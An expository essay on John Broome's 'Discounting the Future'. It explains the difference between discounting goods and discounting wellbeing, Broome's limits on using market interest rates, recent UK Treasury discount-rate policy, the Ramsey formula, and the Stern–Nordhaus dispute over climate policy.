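# John Broome's "Discounting the Future": discounting goods and discounting wellbeing

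## Why future goods can be worth less when future wellbeing is not

Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Governments do it in cost-benefit analysis, where they add up, in money terms, the costs and benefits of a road, a dam or a climate policy. The arithmetic is compound interest in reverse. At 5% a year, $100 of benefit arriving in fifty years counts as about $8.72 today, and $100 arriving in a century counts as about 76 cents.

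Most economists treat discounting as routine. Many philosophers find it indefensible, because they cannot see how a date alone could change the value of anything, and they suspect that living people use it to favour themselves over their descendants. John Broome, a British philosopher who began as an economist, thought the two sides were mostly talking about different things. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) explained to philosophers what economists are doing when they discount, and where they take it too far. He published the paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and reprinted it as a chapter of *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome 1999).

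Economists usually discount commodities, meaning goods that people buy and sell, or that an analyst can value by what people would pay for them, such as street lighting. When philosophers discuss discounting, they usually mean discounting wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. A sack of rice does less for someone with a full larder than for someone with an empty one, even if the two people matter equally. If people in the future have fuller larders, a sack of rice delivered to them is worth less than a sack delivered now, even though their wellbeing counts as much as ours.

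Broome considers plans that public authorities make on behalf of everyone, and asks which of the available actions would have the best results. He takes no side on the separate question of what a democratic government ought to do, given what its voters want. He also leaves open whether wellbeing itself should be discounted, which he calls pure discounting. For contrast, he assumes that the pure discount rate (the yearly rate at which the value of wellbeing falls with time) should be zero, which he believes is the majority view. He argues for that view elsewhere, chiefly in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) and in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, a 2016 handbook chapter.

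Broome thought that philosophers and economists mostly misunderstand each other about discounting. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers who had published on discounting the same questions that an earlier survey had asked economists. The mean long-run rate for consumption was 2.27% in both groups. For the pure rate, the median philosopher chose 0.075% and the median economist 0.5%. Over a century, the first leaves about 93% of the weight on wellbeing and the second about 61%. So Broome seems to have been right that the professions agree about discounting goods, but somewhat too hopeful that they agree about wellbeing. The philosophers' figures are thin, since only eleven of them would name a rate for consumption.

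Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, uses separate symbols for the discount factors on wellbeing and on consumption. Δ(t) is the weight on wellbeing at time t. R(t) is the largest amount of consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit of consumption at time t. Δ(t) can be 1 at every date while R(t) falls year after year.

### The pure method

Suppose a government must choose whether to restrict greenhouse gas emissions, and knows for certain how history would unfold either way. Broome pictures each history as a grid, with time on the horizontal axis and every possible person on the vertical axis. Each person who comes to exist has a graph in their row that traces their wellbeing from birth to death. In his illustration, which is not a forecast, restricting emissions leaves people in the near future worse off because they bear the cost, but later there are more people,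 and they live longer and better lives.

Deciding between the two histories requires combining all the wellbeing in each grid into a single judgement of how good that history is. Broome calls this the pure method. The pure discount rate enters only at this stage, where it determines whether wellbeing further to the right counts for less.

Hardly anyone could carry out this method. It requires a measure of wellbeing that can be compared between people and between times, and economists seriously doubt that one exists. It also requires tracing every effect of a project through an interconnected economy. For instance, if the government borrows or raises taxes to build a road, private firms may invest less, and people may consume less decades later as a result. Finally, the analyst needs an ethical theory to determine how to combine the entries in the grid.

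Even the obvious theory, which adds up wellbeing date by date, has a problem. In the 1992 book, Broome imagines regular floods that shorten people's lives without making those lives worse while they last. People respond by having more children, so the population at any one time stays the same. A formula that scores each date separately and then combines the scores shows no loss, although most of us would say something bad had happened. Broome sets this problem aside to consider discounting fairly, because nobody can discount later wellbeing without first assigning wellbeing to a date.

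### The market price method

Economists look to market prices for a shortcut through all this. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, still count market prices as one of the two dominant approaches to setting public discount rates, alongside ethical argument about how to treat different times.

Broome uses an example of wine and work to explain why prices reflect the relative value of goods to people. Suppose an hour's work earns $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5, and each week you decide how long to work and how much wine to buy. If you valued two bottles more than an hour of leisure, you would work another hour and buy two more. As you continued, you would grow tired and enjoy each extra bottle less, because commodities have diminishing marginal value, which means that the more of one you have, the less wellbeing an extra unit brings. You would stop when two more bottles were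 worth exactly one more hour of leisure to you. Everyone faces the same prices and adjusts in this way, so the two-to-one price ratio matches the relative value of leisure and wine, at the margin, for each person who buys and sells them.

Suppose a project uses labour to make wine and yields more than two bottles per hour of work. If the people who do the work also drink the wine, they all gain, so we can judge the project without a theory of how to weigh one person's wellbeing against another's. Cost-benefit analysis rests on this reasoning. The analyst lists what a project uses and produces, values everything at market prices (or at what people would pay, where there is no market), and approves the project if it shows a profit.

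But suppose someone forces the workers to do it without pay and gives the wine to others. The project is just as profitable at market prices, but it may well do more harm than good. Prices reflect how each person ranks wine against leisure, but not how one person's wine compares with another person's leisure. This omission matters most when some people are rich and others poor, since a dollar is probably worth much more to the poor. Broome has since made the same complaint, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, against the US Environmental Protection Agency, which in 2023 valued lives by people's willingness to pay for them.

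Broome sets this problem aside for comparisons between generations, although it might be expected to be worst there because generations may differ enormously in wealth. His reason is that the market price method, applied across time, uses only the values that people now alive place on present and future commodities, so it never has to weigh future people's valuations against ours. He considers this omission a serious fault in itself, and it is one of his reasons for thinking market rates unreliable over very long periods.

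The market price method is meant as a shortcut to the pure method's answer. Broome quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who calls a full accounting of everyone's consumption at every date the "correct" procedure and looks for shortcuts only because nobody can carry it out. So the market price method succeeds if it gives the answer the pure method would have given.

### What next year's wine costs today

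Broome treats the same good at different dates as different commodities, each with a price paid now. Suppose you have $100 and wine costs $5 a bottle. You can buy twenty bottles today, or you can put the money in a bank at 10% interest and have $110 next year. If wine then costs $5.25 a bottle, your $110 will buy about twenty-one bottles. So $100 today buys about twenty-one bottles of next year's wine, at about $4.76 each.

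If you pay for both now, a bottle of wine today costs 5% more than a bottle delivered next year. Broome calls this 5% the own interest rate of wine. It is roughly the bank's interest rate minus the percentage rise in the price of wine, so it can differ between commodities. If the price had risen to $5.50, the $110 would have bought twenty bottles, and wine's own interest rate would have been zero.

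Most commodities have a positive rate, which Broome attributes chiefly to production rather than to buyers' impatience. Because trees grow, a landowner can cut down a wood this year or wait and harvest 5% more timber next year, and prices have to reflect that difference. If next year's timber were too expensive relative to this year's, all landowners would leave their trees standing, and the lack of timber would push up this year's price until cutting was worthwhile again. If this year's timber were too expensive, they would all cut down their trees now, and this year's price would drop.

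A whole economy works in much the same way. People can consume less this year and invest more, and next year's extra output is greater than the consumption they gave up. Broome calls such technology "fertile". Technology is fertile under present conditions, but that may not last. Runaway global warming or the exhaustion of resources could make future commodities more expensive than present ones, which would make own interest rates negative.

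### How buyers come to value later goods less

Prices match people's relative values at the margin. So if next year's wine is cheaper than this year's, people must value an extra bottle of it less, even though the wine is just as good. Broome sets aside the possibility that people enjoy wine less as they age, which leaves two important explanations.

One reason future goods can be worth less is rising consumption. If wine will be cheaper next year, a buyer who cares equally about wellbeing in both years will save some money now and plan to drink more next year. The more the buyer plans to drink next year, the less wellbeing an extra bottle would add then. The buyer therefore keeps shifting purchases to next year until the difference in the wellbeing an extra bottle adds matches the difference in price.

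The other is imprudence, Broome's word for discounting one's own future wellbeing. An imprudent buyer may plan to drink the same amount in both years, so an extra bottle would bring the same wellbeing in either year. The buyer values the later bottle less only because it comes later.

The 1992 book has the algebra behind this. Let w(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, let i be the interest rate, and let d be the rate at which the person discounts their own future wellbeing. Someone who maximises w(c₁) + w(c₂)/(1 + d), and who can move consumption between the two years at the rate i, will settle where

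w′(c₁) = w′(c₂) × (1 + i)/(1 + d).

Here w′ is the wellbeing that one more unit brings. If i is 5% and d is zero, an extra unit next year must bring about 4.8% less wellbeing than an extra unit this year, so consumption has to rise. The size of the rise depends on how quickly the wellbeing from an extra unit falls as consumption grows. If the value of an extra bottle of wine is inversely proportional to the number one has, a person who drinks 100 bottles this year will drink 105 next year. If d is also 5%, the two rates cancel and consumption stays level. An analyst who looks only at the price finds the same 5% in both cases, but it reflects a difference in the wellbeing an extra bottle brings only in the first case.

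The two attitudes to discounting are consistent, but that alone doesn't justify discounting goods. Discounting goods is a sound guide to wellbeing when people will be better off later. Broome bases his case on this condition in the handbook chapter, using rice as the example. Economic growth generally makes later people richer, and a given amount of rice adds less to a richer person's wellbeing. Prioritarians, who hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off, have a second reason to discount the rice. Broome points out that both reasons apply just as well between rich and poor people living at the same time, yet cost-benefit analysts, who routinely discount goods for richer people in the future, rarely do so for richer people today.

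### Parfit's and Cowen's objections

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that we would do better without discount rates of this kind. He considers the argument from opportunity costs, which are what we give up by choosing one thing over another. If we fell timber today, for example, we give up the larger quantity we could have had next year. Parfit grants that such costs are real, but says economists could list each benefit and cost with its date, without using a discount rate. He thinks this would be less misleading on any important question, because a discount rate hides the reason for discounting, and people keep applying the rate where that reason no longer holds.

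Broome replies that prices already reflect this. Timber today is more expensive than timber next year because using it today means giving up a larger amount next year. Without prices, an analyst would have to trace each load of timber and concrete through the economy to its effects on everyone's wellbeing at every date, which is the pure method. He calls the market price method "a hundred times more practical", and thinks Parfit's attention to hard cases made him forget the mundane ones.

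This seems right for a bridge or a power station. It answers Parfit less well, because he was writing about important questions, such as nuclear waste. Broome's view of projects on that scale is close to Parfit's, since Broome concludes that no shortcut is available for global warming.

Parfit also objects to calling this a discount for time. If later benefits count for less because they go to richer people, he argues, the discount is for wealth, and we should say so. Broome compares it to the evening rate for telephone calls, which is a discount for calling in the evening even though the reason calls are cheaper then is that fewer people are using the lines. The comparison shows that the name is legitimate, but it doesn't remove Parfit's practical worry. Some of our successors may turn out poorer than we are, and people using a rate labelled "time" may not notice that the reason for the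 discount no longer applies.

In 1992, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument against discounting. According to Broome, they argued that interest rates are positive only because people save too little. They believed that present and future commodities have the same value, so if future ones are cheaper, we should buy more of them by saving more. That would raise the price of future commodities, and at the best level of saving the interest rate would be zero, leaving no reason to discount.

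Broome doubts that saving affects interest rates much. If people saved more, foresters might let their trees grow older. Old trees grow slowly, so the rate of return would drop, but he expects such effects to be small. In any case, his argument depends only on market rates being positive now.

In his main reply, Broome grants Cowen and Parfit's premise that we save too little. If people saved more, the economy would grow faster, and income per head would be rising long before the interest rate reached zero. People gain less from an extra unit of goods as they get richer, so even at the right level of saving, future goods would be worth less than present ones, and the interest rate would be positive, as it should be. This argument doesn't require counting later wellbeing for less. It does depend on extra saving still producing growth, and Broome limits the claim to present environmental conditions.

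## When market interest rates are the wrong guide

The market price method is reliable only as far as market prices match the wellbeing that goods bring. Broome thinks they match it well enough for most everyday projects, but he raises three objections that limit how far we should trust the method.

### One rate for every good

In theory, an analyst should discount each good at its own interest rate. In practice, analysts discount all goods at the "real" interest rate, a weighted average of many goods' own rates. This does little harm for most goods, because the economy produces them and much the same technology determines how quickly this year's output can be turned into next year's, so their own rates are similar.

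Broome discusses leisure as an exception in the 1992 book. An hour of leisure costs you the wage you could have earned, and wages usually rise faster than prices. If the real interest rate is 5% and wages outpace prices by 2% a year, leisure's own interest rate is about 3%. An analyst who discounts future leisure at 5% therefore undervalues it.

Scarce resources that nobody can produce have own interest rates further from the average. Oil left in the ground doesn't grow as timber does, so owners will leave some there only if they expect its price to rise as fast as money grows in the bank. If it does, $100 today buys as much of next year's oil as of this year's, so oil's own interest rate is zero. Economists call this the Hotelling rule. Broome applies it to one of Parfit's examples, beautiful countryside that a government might destroy to build an airport. Parfit thought it wrong to discount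 the countryside, and Broome agrees, adding that the market price method would give the same answer if analysts applied it properly.

Broome is right that the countryside shouldn't be discounted at timber's rate, but the move to a rate of zero seems a little quick. An owner of oil can choose when to sell it, but nobody can save this summer's walks for next summer. Nothing forces the value of a walk to rise at the rate of interest, so its own rate could be well above zero. A rate of zero needs some further argument about how the countryside will benefit people later. Broome begins one in the 1992 book, where he suggests that living in attractive surroundings brings people the same benefit at any date.

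### Saving lives later

In another of Parfit's examples, factories cause congenital deformities among people born nearby. Analysts often gave less weight to deformities in the distant future than to present ones. Parfit thought this was a mistake, because a deformity does the same damage to a life whenever it happens. Broome agrees, assuming we don't discount wellbeing. He uses the term "constant-wellbeing commodity" for anything that adds the same amount of wellbeing whenever it comes. Sparing someone a deformity is one, and saving a life seems to be another.

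Parfit conceded that where goods can compensate for a deformity, it would cost less today to compensate someone born in fifty years, because we could set up a fund now and let it earn interest. At 5%, each dollar would become about $11.47. Broome thinks Parfit should not have conceded this, because the victim would also need more goods. Future goods are cheaper because an extra unit of them brings less benefit, so it takes proportionately more of them to make up for the same harm, and the two effects cancel out. This reply assumes that later goods bring less wellbeing at the rate the market implies. Broome's own third objection is that they may not, and in that case Parfit's concession was correct.

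Lifesaving is a harder case because the economy produces it. Hospitals, factory safety devices and anti-smoking campaigns save lives using resources that we could invest instead. Suppose a health service can either save 100 people this year or invest the money at 5% and save 105 next year. Lifesaving is then cheaper next year, just as timber is. That was a reason to value next year's timber less than this year's, but a life saved next year adds as much wellbeing as a life saved now.

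Broome answers that a price matters only as evidence of value, and that it is good evidence only where people have adjusted to it, as they do with timber. Lifesaving has no market in which people could adjust to its price. If lifesaving is cheaper next year and just as valuable, the economy isn't in equilibrium, and we have no reason to discount lifesaving at a rate that comes from trade in other things.

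But this has an absurd consequence. If saving 105 people next year is better than saving 100 this year, the health service should close its wards and invest the money. Next year it will have to choose between saving 105 people and saving about 110 the year after, so it should wait again. After fifty years it could save about 1,147 people, but by the same reasoning it should still wait, so it would never save anyone.

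Broome suggests a possible way out. A twenty-year-old with a long and happy life ahead gains far more from rescue than a ninety-year-old does, and a society will generally begin with the people who have most to gain. So if we keep putting off rescues in order to perform more of them later, each extra rescue will add less wellbeing. Eventually the lower cost of later rescues will only just make up for their smaller benefit, and it would be wrong to wait any longer. At that point lifesaving is no longer a constant-wellbeing commodity, and we should discount it.

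Buyers and sellers of timber push the economy towards the corresponding point, but nothing comparable happens with lifesaving. Broome accepts that we may already have reached that point, but he sees no reason to think so, and we can't find out from any market rate. We have to estimate directly how much wellbeing we would add by saving lives at different dates.

Suppose a government finds that saving a life in 2050 would add as much wellbeing as saving one now, and at lower cost. It should count the two lives equally, but then it seems to have a reason to move money out of today's hospitals. In the 1992 book, Broome discusses a similar case as a problem about sacrifice. If the resources that save one person now could save two in twenty years (a return of about 3.5% a year), counting everyone equally might require the present generation to give up much of its medicine. He accepts Parfit's reply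 that this is no argument for discounting. If the sacrifice is too great, we should set a minimum level of wellbeing for every generation, and count it as especially bad when any generation falls below that level. Such a minimum would also give the government a reason to keep today's hospitals open.

### People who cannot trade

Broome's second objection is that most people affected by a long project take no part in the market. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and he expected the main benefits of controlling global warming to come more than a century later. Many living people care about their descendants and save for them. But Broome assumes in the 1992 book that a typical person cares more about their own benefits than about other people's, so prices still understate what future goods are worth.

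Broome thinks that technology largely determines interest rates, so rates would be much the same even if future people could somehow trade. Their absence from the market still makes a practical difference, because it affects how resources are shared between generations. To show this, Broome imagines a trust that borrows against future generations' earnings and buys resources for them to use. Future goods are worth much more to the trust than to us, so it would start by buying a great many of them. This would raise their price, lower interest rates, and move resources from us to our successors. Once the economy reached a new equilibrium, interest rates would be about where they started, but future people would have a much larger share of the world's resources and we would have less.

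Two economies can therefore have the same interest rate but divide resources between generations very differently. Broome concludes that we have our present share only because future people cannot bid against us. A government that took their interests into account now, before any such transfer, would use discount rates below the market's. This would shift resources to future generations, as the trust would have done.

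Broome gives a slightly different version of this in his 1992 book, where he suggests that interest rates could settle lower if a government invested heavily on behalf of future people. In both versions, today's market rate is too high for a government that wants to give future people's interests their full weight.

Economists have disagreed about whether a government should give future people's wellbeing more weight than its present citizens do. A. C. Pigou thought it should, and called the state "the trustee for unborn generations". Stephen Marglin thought it axiomatic that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, including any concern they have for posterity. Broome does not take a side, because he is asking only which action would have the best results. Future people's wellbeing is part of how good the results are, whatever a government's duties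 may be.

This seems a fair way to avoid the quarrel, and Marglin's view doesn't support market rates in any case. In the 1992 book, Broome explains Marglin's argument that saving for posterity is partly a public good. Each of us is glad when other people save for the future but would rather leave the saving to them, so we all save less than we would if everyone had to contribute. A government that wanted only to satisfy living voters would then use a rate below the market's. Other economists have replied that people would cut their own saving to offset whatever the government did, and Broome thinks the reply is valid within certain limits.

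### Imprudence and growth

The third objection is that people may be imprudent. If they discount their own future wellbeing, the market will discount later goods by more than those goods' smaller contribution to wellbeing justifies.

Many economists would say this doesn't matter, because it isn't a public authority's business to overrule people's choices. But Pigou thought the state should protect the future against our "irrational discounting". Broome again leaves the political question aside.

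Broome doesn't claim that people are imprudent. Alfred Marshall and Pigou both believed they were, but in the 1992 book Broome says he doesn't know what evidence they had. People might value later consumption less without being imprudent, because they expect to be richer, because they will enjoy it less when they are old, or because they might die first. Broome also finds a mathematical error in a 1981 paper by Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey, who claimed to have compelling evidence of imprudence. The evidence that remains rests on what he calls "very sketchy figures". He therefore gave the objection little weight in 1992.

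Broome derives the strictest condition in "Discounting the Future" from the fact that technology keeps interest rates positive almost whatever happens. He had used this fact for a different purpose two years earlier. Because interest rates are positive, people must come to value an extra unit of later goods less than an extra unit now, either because they will be consuming more by then or because they are imprudent. If consumption isn't rising, the reason must be imprudence.

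Both causes can also operate together. If the interest rate is 5% and people discount their own future wellbeing at 2%, the equation from the 1992 book implies that an extra unit of goods next year adds roughly 2.9% less wellbeing than one now. We then have reason to discount goods at only that rate, not at the full 5%.

If we shouldn't discount wellbeing, positive interest rates justify discounting goods only when people are getting richer. Broome calls this "a severe limitation on our right to discount future commodities". A stagnant economy could have an interest rate of 5% for a century, but it would be a mistake to use that rate to value the goods of people born a hundred years from now.

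Broome's argument needs correcting where he says that people in general can increase their consumption over time only if the economy is growing. Everyone could consume more when old than when young, while each generation lived exactly as the last one did. Total consumption would then stay level, and interest rates could be positive even if everyone were prudent. Broome's conclusion still holds, and this case may even strengthen it. A young person in fifty years would be exactly as well off as a young person today, and would gain just as much from an extra sack of rice. We would therefore have no reason to discount the rice, although the market would discount it.

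### Why the method fails for climate change

Broome concludes that the market price method is unreliable for any long project with large effects on future generations, and "useless" for projects that aim to limit global warming. He sees no alternative to the pure method for those projects, and so no way to avoid deciding whether to discount wellbeing.

Broome gives further reasons for this verdict in his 1992 book. Prices measure what small changes are worth, but climate policy is a very large change that would itself alter prices. Markets also don't supply interest rates for the very long periods involved. If climate change is going to shrink the world economy in a few decades, the right discount rate on goods might be negative. Broome doesn't find it credible that savers take any of this into account in their expectations.

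Some economists think a government should instead use the rate of return that private firms earn, because public projects draw money away from private investment. Broome thinks this is circular for climate policy. Much private investment releases greenhouse gases, and the firms' returns don't include the damage those gases do. To find the true return, we would have to subtract that damage. Since it is spread over many decades, we would first have to decide how to weigh harms at different dates, which requires a pure discount rate.

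Broome therefore leaves the hardest cases to a method that, by his own account, hardly anyone can carry out. In 1992 he hoped someone would eventually find new shortcuts, but he thought these would also have to start from a pure discount rate.

### What governments do now

In 1992 Broome complained that the British and American governments regularly discounted lifesaving at the same rate as other goods. He thought there was "absolutely no justification" for this, even within the theory they were applying. For example, when the UK Department of Transport assessed a new road, it listed deaths under accident costs and discounted them along with everything else. Broome added that at least one person at the Treasury knew about the mistake.

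The Treasury later adopted a separate discount rate for health. *Discounting* (February 2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, gives a rate of 1.5% a year for effects on health and life and 3.5% for everything else. The difference of two percentage points is the Treasury's allowance for people getting richer. The health rate omits this allowance because an extra year of life will not bring people less wellbeing as their incomes rise. Broome reasons the same way about constant-wellbeing commodities. Both rates fall a little after thirty years. Under the health rate, saving 100 lives fifty years from now counts the same as saving about 50 today, while under the standard rate it would count the same as saving about 20.

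Someone who thinks the pure discount rate should be zero would still object to the half a percentage point of the 1.5% that reflects what the Treasury calls society's "impatience". The rest is an allowance for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks.

The separate health rate may not last. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a single rate of 3% for almost all projects, including those that affect health and the environment. Under their proposal, an analyst would allow for the special character of these goods by giving them a money value in each future year, letting that value rise faster than other prices, and then discounting it like anything else. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% has much the same effect as the existing 1.5% rate. This is Broome's first point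 in another form, since a good's own interest rate is roughly the general rate minus the rise in its relative price.

Much then depends on how quickly the price of health rises. Freeman and Groom think 2% a year could be an acceptable default, but they want research on how much more people will pay for health as they get richer. At their new discount rate of 3%, that default would mean discounting health at about 1% a year.

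Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in 2008 that climate economics should allow for rising relative prices of environmental goods. As those goods become scarcer compared with manufactured ones, people will give up more manufactured goods to keep them. Freeman and Groom recommend by default that the relative price of ecosystem services should rise as fast as incomes, which they expect to grow by 1.5% a year. If ordinary goods are discounted at 3% a year, ecosystem services are then discounted at about 1.5%, which is still above the zero rate that Broome thought right for Parfit's countryside. Freeman and Groom would separately value things that other goods cannot replace, and the countryside under the airport might well be one of them.

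In September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the general rate to 3%, with full details to follow in the October budget, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The change raises the present value of £100 of benefit in thirty years from about £36 to about £41.

Freeman and Groom would give up standard rates for the longest projects. A small error in the rate compounds every year, so they recommend "explicit welfare analysis" for effects more than 125 years away, and also for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to transform the economy. This sounds much like Broome's pure method, and they recommend it for much the same kind of project. They also want the government to publish the project's undiscounted benefits and costs for each period when a project affects several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Parfit asked economists for a similar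 list in 1984.

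## The Ramsey formula and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

An analyst who doesn't use market rates for the longest projects needs another way to choose a discount rate. Most economists use a formula that developed from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) assumed that later enjoyments count for as much as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

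Ramsey then discounted later enjoyments anyway in the second half of the paper, to see how the answer would change. He suggested a rate at which an enjoyment counts half as much if it comes a century later, which is about 0.7% a year. He also warned against confusing this rate with the rate at which people discount money, since an extra pound brings less enjoyment as a person's spending rises. Broome drew much the same distinction 66 years later.

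Ramsey may not always have opposed discounting so strongly. In an earlier after-dinner talk, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he said that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the "present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

### The formula

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate of g a year. Let η be the percentage by which the wellbeing from an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much wellbeing from an extra unit, and if η is 2, they gain a quarter as much. The wellbeing from an extra unit therefore falls at a rate of ηg a year. If we also discount wellbeing itself at the pure rate δ, the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of δ + ηg a year.

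In symbols, the value of a unit of consumption at time t, compared with a unit now, is

R(t) = e^(−δt) × w′(c_t) / w′(c_0),

where w′(c) is, as before, the wellbeing that one more unit brings. If w′(c) is proportional to c^(−η), and c grows at the rate g, then R(t) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t). So the goods discount rate is

ρ = δ + ηg.

The first term is Broome's pure discounting, and the second is his discount on goods that go to richer people. Someone can set δ at zero and still discount goods heavily. For example, a 2005 French government report set δ at zero, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which gave a goods rate of 4%. If δ is zero and consumption isn't growing, the formula gives a goods rate of zero, consistent with the condition Broome had already put on discounting commodities.

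The second term isn't purely factual, however. For a utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing, η depends only on how much extra consumption benefits people. A prioritarian, who also gives priority to the worse off, will choose a higher η.

### Broome's case for a zero pure rate

In the 1992 book, Broome argues that the whole utilitarian tradition supports counting everyone's wellbeing equally, so anyone who wants to count later wellbeing for less must give a reason. He examines the proposed reasons and finds none that would justify discounting serious harms. He also criticizes arguments from his own side. For example, he thinks the philosopher John Rawls was wrong to claim that any preference for earlier times would make different generations judge by different weights, since they could all agree to use one steady rate.

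The later handbook chapter has a better argument. Broome concedes that the intuition in favour of impartiality is weaker than it first appears. Most of us think parents may care more about their own children than about other people's, and the economist Kenneth Arrow thought we may likewise favour people who are near us in time. But which people count as near in time changes as time passes.

Suppose a government in 2020 gives extra weight to people who are already alive and chooses the best policy on that basis. By 2023 some of those people have died and new people have been born, so the weights have changed and the policy may no longer be the best. The government could have predicted this in 2020, so it would be right to adopt the policy while knowing that in three years it would be right to condemn it. Broome thinks no rational agent can plan like this. Parents don't have this problem because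 a parent has a single point of view, while a government's point of view changes over time.

We could avoid the problem by applying a single rate to all of history, so that everyone, whenever they live, gives the same relative weight to any two dates. But then people count for more the further back they lived. In the 1992 book, Broome tests this on Shakespeare, who seems to have thought that literary immortality was a great benefit to an author. If he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his fame. At a pure rate of 1% a year, his wellbeing would count about 59 times as much as that of someone alive today, which hardly anyone would accept.

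So a discounter has to choose between valuing Shakespeare's wellbeing above that of the living and changing their mind as time passes. Changing their mind may be less bad than Broome thinks. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves distinguishes between foreseeing that you will regret a decision and foreseeing that you will try to reverse it. In her example, Ben's future enjoyment loses 60% of its value to him for each day he has to wait, but he doesn't discount the past. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. On Tuesday he still agrees with his choice. By Wednesday he wishes he had waited, but he has already eaten the doughnut, so he regrets his plan without ever having abandoned it partway through.

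Broome's government is in a worse position than Ben. It gives one weight to the living and another to the unborn, so a child born in 2022 moves from one group to the other, and the government may want to abandon plans it has not yet carried out. Ramsey noticed a similar difficulty with any discount rate that changes with distance in time. If we discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, people living in 2000 would weigh 2000 against 2050 differently from how we had weighed them in advance. Broome's argument therefore seems very strong against favouring the living as a group, but it is weaker against someone who discounts forward from the present at a steady rate and can accept some regret.

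Broome gives little weight to another argument, from Tyler Cowen. Doctors can freeze an embryo, so the same person might live now or a century from now. Suppose she would be equally well off either way and nobody else would be affected. Discounting wellbeing implies that her living later would be worse, although it would be worse for no one. Broome suspended judgement on this argument in 1992, and in the handbook chapter he calls it "not a very powerful argument". Anyone who already thinks later wellbeing is worth less will make an exception for this case.

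### Does a zero rate ask too much of us?

Ramsey found that if we count all future people equally, we may have to save an enormous amount for them. He assumed that there is a highest level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and that a nation should save enough to reach it or get ever closer to it. If we save a pound less this year, we enjoy spending it, but we slightly delay our progress towards Bliss. We should save up to the point where the enjoyment of spending another pound equals the loss from the delay. Using illustrative figures, Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

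The formula shows where such numbers come from. Take the simplest case, in which output is proportional to capital and there is no new technology. If investments return i a year and people save a share s of their income, consumption grows at s × i. On the best plan, i equals δ + ηg, so

s = (i − δ) / (ηi).

When δ is zero, the saving rate s is 1/η, whatever the rate of return. If η is 1.5, people should save two thirds of their income, which is about what Arrow found when he objected to a zero δ. But raising δ is a fairly weak remedy. With a 5% return, a δ of 2% would still require people to save 40%. Leaving δ at zero and raising η to 3 would lower the figure to 33%. New technology can also lower it, because it makes later people richer without sacrifice from us.

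Broome replies in the handbook chapter that the sacrifice seems especially unfair because we would be making it for people who will probably be richer than we are. A sufficiently strong prioritarianism would give less weight to their gains, which would raise η and reduce the sacrifice without discounting anyone's wellbeing because of when it occurs. The 1992 book gives another reply, which is to set a minimum level of wellbeing for every generation.

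However, Broome had already rejected prioritarianism in 2008, in *The Ethics of Climate Change* in Scientific American, so he can't use this reply to defend his own view. It still shows that people who worry about excessive sacrifice don't have to discount wellbeing. The minimum level isn't an easy substitute, because if it is especially bad for a generation to fall below some line, then wellbeing matters more to those below it than to those above it, which looks a lot like giving priority to the worse off. Broome could instead say that η is in fact high, or that we aren't always obliged to do what would have the best results. Otherwise he has to accept that the best plan might demand a great deal from us.

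### What Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

In a 2006 review of climate change for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern and his team called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Most earlier economic studies had recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose DICE model connects the world economy to the climate, had reached that conclusion in much of his work.

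Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced the difference to discounting. He revised this draft for publication as Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Stern defended his choices in a lecture, Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*. Their figures, with growth rounded, were roughly these:

| | δ | η | g | ρ |
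|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, 2006 draft | 3% | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 article | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Stern's 0.1% accounts only for the chance that humanity becomes extinct. In the *Scientific American* article, Broome compared Stern's 1.4% with Nordhaus's rate of roughly 6%. With continuous compounding, a trillion dollars' worth of goods a century from now is worth $247 billion today at Stern's rate and $2.5 billion at 6%. The costs of cutting emissions come early and most of the benefits come a century or more later, so this hundredfold difference is enough to reverse the conclusion.

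Stern and Nordhaus both distinguished the two kinds of discounting, and Nordhaus, like Broome before him, told his readers to keep the rate on wellbeing separate from the rate on goods. In Nordhaus's 2006 draft, almost all of his disagreement with Stern was about δ. By 2007 he had lowered δ and raised η, and only about a third of the gap between their goods rates came from pure discounting. He changed his summary accordingly, from blaming Stern's near-zero pure rate in the draft to blaming that rate "combined with a specific utility function", meaning a low η, in the article.

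Nordhaus showed how much η matters by running his model three times for the 2006 draft. With his usual assumptions, the best tax on carbon in 2005 was $17.12 a ton. When he lowered δ to 0.1% and left η at 1, the values Stern used, the tax rose to $159. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25 so that the model would again fit the actual return on capital, and the tax fell to $19.55. He recalculated the dollar amounts before publication but reached the same conclusion. A government could therefore accept everything Broome says about impartiality and still arrive at a policy close to Nordhaus's.

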